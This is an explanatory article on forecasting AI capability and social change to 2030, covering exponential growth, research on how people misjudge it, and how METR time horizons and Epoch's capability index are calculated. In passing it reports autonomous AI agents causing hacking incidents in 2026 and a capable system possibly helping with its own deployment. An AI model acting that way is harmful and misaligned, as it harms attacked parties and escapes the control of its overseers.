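# Forecasting AI and society in 2030: why trend lines mislead and which predictions hold up

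## What a forecast for 2030 has to predict

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a given date, how widely people will use them and what their use will change. Governments, research institutes and AI companies all publish such forecasts, many of which are now for 2030. They cover general-purpose AI, which includes models such as ChatGPT or Claude that handle many tasks, from writing text and code to answering scientific questions.

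The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with guidance from over 100 experts, describes three inputs that drive AI progress: computing power, data and better algorithms. All three have grown exponentially in recent years. Extending these trends to 2030 is useful only if they measure what the forecaster wants to know, and often they don't.

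### Growth by doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period. A single number, the doubling time, then describes its pace. If x₀ is the value at the start, t the time since then and d the doubling time, the value at time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Suppose the best AI model today can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. The best model can do four-hour tasks after one year, 16-hour tasks after two, and 256-hour tasks after four, which is more than six working weeks. The last six months add 128 hours, slightly more than the 127 added over the previous three and a half years.

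People also quote the pace as a yearly factor. For a doubling time of d months, that factor is 2^(12/d), so seven months gives a factor of about 3.3 and 3.6 months gives about ten. The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* reports that one well-known measure grew by a factor of about three a year before 2024 and about ten a year by the time of the post. Bengio and colleagues put the growth of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at a factor of about five a year for the largest models, which is a doubling time of a little over five months. At that rate, training compute grows by a factor of roughly 3,000 in five years.

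On an ordinary chart such a series looks flat for a long time and then seems to explode, although its pace has never changed. A logarithmic scale removes the illusion, because on it equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 128 to 256. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula gives

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. A different starting value only moves it up or down.

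The best-known chart in the field comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It plots the time horizon of leading models, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. As Understanding AI notes, a straight line on this chart indicates exponential progress. Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that requiring an 80 per cent success rate gives shorter horizons, but they still grow exponentially.

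The formula has no upper limit, but most real quantities do. ChatGPT had roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 and around 800 million in late 2025, according to the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). That is two doublings in about sixteen months. Another three and a half at the same pace would take the number past the world's population in the first half of 2028, so growth must slow before 2030.

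### Capability, deployment and social change

People use "AI progress" to mean both that AI can complete longer tasks and that more people use it, but a forecast of one doesn't predict the other. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three targets that forecasters tend to conflate: capability, deployment and social transformation. A capability exists once any AI system has it, probably inside the company that developed the system. Deployment occurs when firms have integrated that capability into widely used products or workflows. Social transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

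RAND discloses that language models did the primary drafting of this report, with human researchers directing, checking and revising, which is a reason to look up its historical statistics elsewhere. The distinction is conceptual, so it should be judged by its usefulness, and the Government Office for Science found that it needed a similar one. Its first scenarios, from 2023, treated job losses as part of AI adoption. After peer review, the Office separated the two to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects jobs. In two of its new scenarios, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030, but almost everything else differs. One describes an economic boom with people still involved in most work, and the other describes widespread displacement of workers.

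Sarma and colleagues illustrate the point with two imaginary experts. An AI researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, meaning systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. An economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be correct. Suppose an analyst writes in 2026 that AGI will exist by 2030 and that office employment will therefore collapse by 2030. A laboratory builds AGI in 2029, but employers need years to reorganise their work around it, regulators act slowly, and the labour market changes only in 2045. The analyst was right about the technology but fifteen years out about its effect on society, because they assumed that employment would collapse as soon as AGI existed.

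Assuming a long delay between capability and use every time would be just as careless. Software reaches its users through the cloud within hours, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Bengio and colleagues find experts divided on whether the gap will narrow quickly or persist.

The stages also don't have to arrive in order. Autonomous AI agents caused several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, after which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading laboratories to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Politicians and executives did not wait for the productivity statistics to change before arguing about a slowdown.

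Capability is also hard for outsiders to observe. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was using internal models more capable than any it had released. A forecast that AI will be able to do some task by 2030 could come true inside such a company, and outsiders might learn of it months later or have to take the company's word for it.

### The forms a forecast can take

A point forecast gives one value for one date, such as a prediction that the best model of December 2030 will complete 500-hour tasks. Anyone can check it, but it will almost certainly be wrong, and it doesn't show how large the error is likely to be. A probability distribution does, by giving a probability to each range of outcomes. A forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance that the figure stays below 50 hours, a 50 per cent chance that it exceeds 500, and a 10 per cent chance that it exceeds 10,000. If a colleague gave the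 same middle value but a range of only 400 to 600 hours, a government that relied on her forecast would prepare for a much narrower range of outcomes.

For a single event, the distribution reduces to one percentage, which means little without an exact event and a date. In September 2026, the Financial Express reported two such estimates together. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, personally put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, saw effectively no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. The two men surely disagree, but their estimates, taken literally, are compatible, since somebody who expected all the danger to fall between 2031 and 2036 could accept both.

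A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding forecasting records. When the question assumed that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects, the forecasters' estimate was 18 per cent. Sarma and colleagues want more questions of this type because a minister can judge whether a policy would make a difference from a forecast that compares the outcome with and without it, but not from a single probability.

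Trend projections are also conditional, although they are often read as point forecasts. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could complete software projects of several days by the end of the decade, with an 80 per cent success rate, if the length of tasks they can complete kept doubling every seven months. A different doubling time would change the date.

Unlike forecasts, scenarios describe a range of plausible futures without predicting which will happen. The Government Office for Science calls them structured, evidence-informed narratives and says its own are not predictions. It gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, and readers could not simply assign their own. The Office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, and the probabilities of overlapping scenarios need not sum to one. Officials use the scenarios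 to test policies. A retraining programme that works only if AI progress slows is weak, however likely that slowdown is. A scenario can therefore be useful even if it doesn't come true, but it fails if it is incoherent or leaves planners as comfortable as they were before.

### Why 2030

Forecasters choose 2030 partly because it ends a decade and partly out of habit, not because of anything in the technology. Britain's Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and published them in 2025. Departments across the British government used them, and the new edition also looks ahead to 2030. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, chose the same year for the scenarios that Bengio and colleagues reproduce.

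The supply of inputs is a better reason to choose 2030. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used for each frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without meeting a fundamental bottleneck in chip manufacturing or energy production. Experts disagree more sharply about what is sustainable after that. So 2030 is roughly as far as a forecaster can extend the input trends with some support from engineering analysis. Bengio and colleagues also warn that companies may cut their investment sharply if the revenue does not come, so the growth may not happen even if it is feasible.

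OpenAI's financial projections also extend to 2030. The company expects to spend about $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by the Financial Express. 2030 is four years away, which is close enough to matter for the laws and budgets governments are now discussing.

"By 2030" is ambiguous because it can mean by the first day of that year or the last. If a quantity doubles every 3.6 months, the two readings differ by more than three doublings, or a factor of ten.

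### Where AI stood in November 2026

Three leading American developers released new models within ten days in November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

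METR's newest measurements, dated 20 November, appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Frontier models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from the news site The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Models did much worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

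Predictions about mathematics are among the easiest to check. On 26 November, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. By then, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. If mathematicians confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the proof will be a result that few people would have predicted for 2026.

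Results on ordinary office work are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on its internal research work to argue that the length of task AI completes there at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. He compares messy work with tidy test tasks, so his result does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, but it is strong evidence against using METR's trend to forecast office work.

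AI has begun to speed up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks at the company, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the gain to AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the published test scores as showing a speedup of only 1.4 times. METR's assessment discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is right.

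Anyone forecasting jobs or governments in 2030 has to start with figures like these. The forecaster must trust the measurement, extend the trend by four years, decide what could change it, and then guess how fast firms, voters and officials will respond. Which of these steps deserve trust?

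## Why people misjudge exponential growth

Forecasting usually starts with somebody trying to picture the year in question. According to a popular argument, most people's picture of 2030 is bound to be too tame:

1. AI capability grows exponentially.
2. People expect change to be roughly linear, with about the same amount added each year.
3. Enough growth in quantity brings changes in kind.
4. So the 2030 that people picture is too much like the present.

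Psychologists have tested the claim about linear thinking for fifty years, and it holds up well. The conclusion depends just as much on the claims about AI and society, which they can't test in the same way.

### How writers apply the argument to AI

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) quote the physicist Albert Bartlett, who called the inability to understand the exponential function humanity's greatest shortcoming, and warn that policymakers may underestimate how fast and disruptive AI will be. They assume that the length of task that models complete with 80 per cent success will keep doubling every seven months. On that basis, AI in 2030 would be roughly 5,000 times more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 200 times more capable than its GPT-5 (2025). They concede that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world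 tasks.

The blog essay *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* is mostly about changes in kind, and it argues that dramatic change often comes when something crosses a threshold. A virus dies out if each carrier infects an average of 0.9 other people, but it can spread through a whole population if each infects 1.1. The essay suggests that AI may cross such a threshold in adaptability. When machines take over a job, people move to work that hasn't been automated yet, but at some point AI may learn the new work faster than people can retrain.

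The author also imagines 10,000 robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and building enough equipment each year to double their number. By 2065 there are 10 million. The doubling time then falls to six months, and by 2075 there are 10 trillion. Someone who saw only the first doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000, would hardly have expected that total.

Yet the essay discounts claims that AI will revolutionise the world in the next few years. It predicts AI this powerful within 50 years, and conceivably much sooner. A person can accept every premise and still expect a fairly ordinary 2030, because the premises don't specify when AI will reach this level.

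### Fifty years of experiments

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiment in 1975. They showed people a series of numbers, such as an index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so if that growth continues, the index reaches 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

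Wagenaar and Sagaria described the error with a simple model. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, where e is about 2.718 and b sets the pace, people continue it as if the yearly factor were

α · e^(βb)

Here α is usually close to 1, and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, so a perfect extrapolator would have a β of 1. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put the typical β at about 0.20 when people saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. In the example above, b is 1, so a person with a β of 0.20 multiplies by 1.22 each year and arrives at an estimate near 400.

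In the model, if α is 1, people act as though the true doubling time were divided by β. With a β of 0.20, they treat something that doubles every seven months as if it doubled every 35. Over four years it grows 116-fold, but they expect less than threefold growth. The experiments used laboratory series unrelated to AI, so the exact figure may not carry over, but an error even half that size would make a forecast for 2030 badly wrong.

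The 1975 design has a weakness. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objects that no continuation of a series is correct unless the experimenter says what rule produced it. Many curves pass close to 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. A participant who gave a low answer may have understood exponential growth but doubted that it would last. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the study flawed, yet scientists cited it more and more often to explain the COVID-19 pandemic.

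A later experiment, published by the psychologist Keren in 1983, answers the objection. He told Canadian participants that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation had been 70 per cent a year and would stay at that rate. He then asked what the object would cost after another 13 years. The correct answer is $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70. Adding the last year's rise of $1.24 thirteen more times gives $19.12, so the typical participant's estimate was very close to a straight-line projection.

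Jones thinks that people extend a quadratic curve, which accelerates far less than an exponential one. In this example the quadratic gives $55.40. His account fits the results across many series better than the idea that people misjudge the growth rate, but either way people fail to keep multiplying. Experience somewhat helped Keren's Israeli participants, who had recently lived through high inflation. Their answers were above the quadratic curve but still below the exponential one.

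People also underestimated the exponential growth of a real threat, the coronavirus. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of cases in their country on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7 per cent. Participants overestimated the number on the first three days and underestimated it on the last two. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's early remarks about the low number of infections.

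People also make this error with their own money. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years and so grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. Lammers and colleagues, citing a 2009 paper by Stango and Zinman, say the bias affects households' financial decisions more broadly.

Education offers limited protection against misjudging exponential growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* tested 227 university students from fields outside science and engineering in March 2020 and found that they showed exponential growth bias even though they knew about it. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, found that participants who were paid for good answers strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

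### What reduces the error

The simplest remedy is to make people do the multiplication in stages. In another experiment, Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of American cases and that it doubled every three days, then asked for the number 15 days later. Half answered straight away. The others first estimated four intermediate values, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173 per cent higher. They also supported social distancing more strongly. In a separate experiment, a short warning that many people forget how the spread speeds up had a similar effect, although it corrected only part of the error. The evidence for the shifts in support for distancing was modest, since chance would produce differences that large in about two of every hundred experiments if there were no real effect.

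Logarithmic charts also help. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment with 122 participants during the pandemic, in which people underestimated growth most on ordinary scales and less on logarithmic ones. This is probably because exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic scale, and people extend straight lines well. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with almost no bias. But someone can extend the line correctly and still not grasp what a value 5,000 times higher would mean.

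Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Dutch students series that fell exponentially instead of rising, allowed 30 seconds for each, and told them to use intuition rather than formal mathematics. About a quarter of those who predicted a later value got it right, and the median β rose from about 0.20 to between 0.54 and 0.65. Part of the gain probably comes from the fact that the answer has to lie between zero and the last number shown, which limits the possible error. Still, a writer could present AI trends as falling series. For example, O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult problem halves in size every three months.

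More data doesn't help people extrapolate exponential growth, as the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* indicates. Cordes and colleagues distinguish arithmetic mistakes, which a calculator removes, from conceptual mistakes, which people still make when they don't understand what to calculate.

All these remedies teach people to work out where a given growth rate leads, but not whether the rate will last. American coronavirus cases reached about 200,000 in March 2020. If they had kept doubling every three days, they would have outnumbered the population of the United States within five weeks. The participants who multiplied correctly understood the danger better, but a forecaster who kept multiplying would soon have predicted far too many cases.

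People misjudge slowdowns too. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports that students vastly underestimated the effect of reducing a high growth rate to a low one, though they did better when they were given the growth as a doubling time. AI enthusiasts who dismiss a slower pace as a detail make the same kind of mistake as doubters who expect a straight line. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months from now on, rather than every 3.6 months as METR recently measured, it will grow 116-fold in four years instead of about 10,000-fold.

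### When a growing number changes little

The argument also holds only if exponential growth in some measure of AI means exponential growth in what AI can do for people or to them. Figures from O'Neill and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They project that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4, but they also report that it scored only about twice as high on a test framework covering ten cognitive domains (57 per cent, against 27 per cent for GPT-4). Neither number is the true ratio of capability. A score that stops at 100 per cent can't keep growing exponentially, and a model that completes tasks three times as long isn't three times as capable in any ordinary sense.

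Suppose that each doubling of task length makes AI more useful by the same fixed amount. Usefulness then depends on the logarithm of task length, so it rises in a straight line when task length grows exponentially. Someone who expects steady, linear change would misjudge task length but still correctly predict how useful AI will be. Whether usefulness behaves this way is an open question, and experiments on human intuition can't answer it.

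Computing offers a precedent. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a microchip doubled about every two years, a factor of 32 in a decade. World output grew far more slowly. *Unrecognizable* cites two thousand years of economic data in which the growth rate has risen. A reader commented that on a logarithmic scale the curve since 1950 looks like a plain exponential, with no further rise in the growth rate. This is a good objection about output, but it applies less to daily life, which computers have changed in ways that economic statistics capture badly.

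Thresholds do exist, and gradual improvement can turn a useless tool into a useful one for a given task. The same reader gave the example of their father, who wanted to transcribe a pile of handwritten documents. GPT-4o produced random letters, but Gemini 3, a later model from Google, transcribed the documents accurately enough to be useful.

But the virus example also shows why thresholds are a poor basis for forecasts. An increase from 0.9 to 1.1 infections per case is less than a quarter, yet it is enough to start an epidemic, while a fifty-fold increase from 0.01 to 0.5 is not. Forecasters need to know where the threshold lies, and they can't work that out from a growth rate. A 10,000-fold increase in task length by 2030 might make AI able to replace whole occupations, or AI might still fall short because of other kinds of obstacles, such as the years that firms take to reorganise.

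### Forecasts that came too early

People underestimate exponential growth, but they also make the opposite mistake, and many inventions have arrived later than forecast. Whatley and Agar (2025) describe a "horizon bias", a tendency to think that technological breakthroughs are closer than they are. They compare it to a long march on which a traveller who can see the destination assumes that the journey is nearly over, though the last mile may be the hardest. The bias is strongest when somebody can list a clear sequence of steps to the breakthrough, because the list leaves out the steps that nobody has thought of.

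Elon Musk has repeatedly postponed his promised self-driving vehicles, and he moved his first mission to Mars from 2022 to 2024, then 2026, then 2028. Politicians and scientists have promised a cure for cancer since Richard Nixon launched his War on Cancer in the 1970s. In the 13th century the monk Roger Bacon correctly foresaw self-propelled vehicles and flying machines, but they came centuries later than he expected.

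The evidence for this bias is weaker than the evidence for exponential growth bias. Whatley and Agar's evidence is a selection of failed predictions. Several of the people they cite were also raising money, so their dates may reflect what investors wanted to hear more than what anyone believed. The record on AI is also mixed. Whatley and Agar wrote in March 2025 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, kept postponing artificial general intelligence just as Musk kept postponing his cars. Since then, models have learned to finish test tasks that take a person a working week, and some forecasters have moved their dates earlier. O'Neill and colleagues note that the median prediction on the platform Metaculus for a first general AI system went from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026.

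The two errors are compatible because a straight line through two points on an exponential curve lies above the curve between those points and below it afterwards. The coronavirus estimates fit this pattern, too high for the early days and too low for the late ones. So does an old saying, quoted in the *Unrecognizable* essay, that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The saying helps little with 2030, because nobody knows whether four years is the short run or the long run for AI. That depends on the doubling time and the effect in question.

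### Rival views of technological history

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams calculated how fast coal extraction was doubling and used the rate to derive a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 or earlier the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Adams expected exponential rather than linear growth, and that expectation misled him.

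His story comes from *Making AI Inevitable* by Fisher and Severini (2025), who think disputes about the future of AI are mostly disputes about history. They call people who expect AI to transform society transformationalists and their opponents skeptics. Both sides have to decide whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. Fisher and Severini argue that none of these questions currently has a scientific answer. Transformationalists expect each innovation to make the next one easier. Skeptics can cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the same progress takes more and more effort.

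Skeptics also extrapolate, and their curves can be just as wrong. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, prefers S-curves, which rise almost exponentially at first and then level off at a ceiling. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent.

Fisher and Severini are convincing about the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis, which concerns all of human history and couldn't be settled by data from the next few years. They are less convincing about 2030, because an employer who can replace a clerk with software doesn't need to know whether the software is truly intelligent, and in four years anyone can check whether AI completes month-long projects. But their analysis exposes a gap in the argument from imagination. The experiments show that people misjudge exponential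 growth when it is presented to them. The belief that AI will keep growing exponentially is separate, and many people hold it because of how they read the history of technology.

### What the argument justifies

A forecaster who has a measured quantity and its growth rate should calculate the result and ignore what feels plausible. Seeming absurd is poor evidence against a result, because the correct answer also seemed absurd to most of Keren's participants. It is better to ask what would stop the growth, and when.

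For questions without a measured quantity, such as what offices or elections will be like, the argument is a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes. It doesn't justify replacing a tame picture of the future with a detailed, dramatic one. Whatley and Agar quote the futurist Jane McGonigal, who recommends imagining the future in vivid, realistic detail but concedes that such detail makes people think an event more likely. It should make the event seem less likely, because each added detail is another thing that has to come true. If a story about 2030 has five independent elements, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the whole story has a chance of about one in three.

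If people are bad at imagining a world after rapid growth, that includes those who predict mass unemployment or the end of disease, so this bias is no reason to believe one dramatic prediction over another. An analyst who gives radical change by 2030 a 1 per cent chance only because she can't picture it should raise her estimate, but she can't work out from the psychology whether to raise it to 5 per cent or to 50.

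## What the trend lines measure

Many forecasts of AI capability in 2030 extend one of two series, METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Researchers calculate both from test results rather than observing them directly, and seemingly minor choices can change the result by more than a year's growth.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, deciding which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

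METR first times people doing each task. It hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and it defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR had no timings for 21 of the original tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from 100 per cent to zero:

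p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. METR fits h and β separately for each model, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

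Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80 per cent horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, this is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and a flatter curve widens the gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the difference was about tenfold, according to figures in a March note by METR (2026) on its modelling choices. The model's 50 per cent horizon was 12 hours, but it could be expected to fail one in five tasks that take a person about 70 minutes.

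With the same β, the formula puts the model's 99 per cent horizon at about 20 seconds, but that number is unreliable. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring such a horizon would take around 300 highly varied and almost error-free tasks in each band of task length. If broken tasks capped every model's score at 98 per cent, every model would have a 99 per cent horizon of zero. Being unable to measure this horizon reliably is a serious gap, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more.

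Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. If the tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line but hardly changes its slope.

### What the hours stand for

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks much faster. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks close to that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

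The hours also depend on whom METR times. Its contractors come to each task without background knowledge, as new employees would. On a small set of real coding jobs from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If that ratio held more widely, a task that takes a contractor a 40-hour week would take an experienced colleague between about two and eight hours.

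Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. In OpenAI's test of freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly track the hours of work, didn't correlate with a model's success.

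A forecaster could still trust the slope if AI improves equally fast at other work, and there is some evidence that it does. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. However, a computer could score even the messy tasks, which is rarely true of office work. Naam argues that requiring automatic scoring fills benchmarks with clear-cut problems. METR adds that AI companies train their models extensively on automatically scored tasks, so it is hard to design one that doesn't overstate the models' ability.

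### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. GPT-2, a model from 2019, would score zero on a set of research-level mathematics problems, and so would its much weaker predecessor. On an easy test, two strong models would both get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch AI uses to join such tests together. They assume that every model has one capability, C, and every benchmark one difficulty, D, and that these determine the score:

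score = σ(α · (C − D))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's questions are closer to one another in difficulty.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but they can be compared indirectly. If models A and B were tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, A can be compared with C through B's two results. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published ECI uses the same method with larger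 numbers.

Capability on this scale has risen in a roughly straight line, by about half a unit a year, while time horizons have grown exponentially. The two results are consistent. For models with both measurements, Ho and colleagues found that this formula predicts the time horizon in minutes fairly well:

horizon ≈ e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

Each increase of 0.19 in C doubles the horizon, so AI progress that looks linear when measured by C looks exponential when measured by the horizon.

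Using the index also means assuming that one number can describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. An index also inherits any bias its benchmarks share. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the benchmark index behind its estimate of Anthropic's speedup covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

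### Why percentages mislead

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so one that started at 2 per cent and doubled every year would hit that limit in the sixth year. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) explains that METR introduced the time horizon to avoid this limit, since hours have no maximum. The post *How to game the METR plot* objects that the horizon might add little information beyond the plain score. Both are calculated from the same successes and failures, and the horizon adds only the time humans take on the tasks.

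Equal gains in percentage points are not equal gains in ability either. Rearranging the formula from Ho and colleagues gives

C − D = (1/α) · ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the score. When a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the logarithm increases by 0.71. When it rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the logarithm increases by 0.81. The first rise is only two points and the second is ten, but they represent nearly the same improvement. A weak model finds most of the questions far too hard, so even a large improvement brings only a few more of them within reach. The same thing happens at the top, where going from 96 to 98 per cent is as large a step as going from 2 to 4.

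Suppose a model starts at 2 per cent on a test and improves at a constant rate, doubling its odds of success, p/(1 − p), each year. Its yearly scores, rounded, are 2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91 and 95 per cent. An observer would see years of failure, then a sudden breakthrough, then a slowdown, although the rate of improvement never changed.

The formula is an approximation, and it is least reliable when scores are very low or very high. On a test of 50 problems, the difference between 2 and 4 per cent is one problem, which a model might solve by luck. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100 per cent.

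Low scores on new tests need similar caution. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark, published in November, that covers fields such as chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12 per cent, but this doesn't mean that AI can do 12 per cent of the work in those fields. METR acknowledges that benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. That choice is part of why scores on new tests tend to start low and rise quickly.

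### When the tests become too easy

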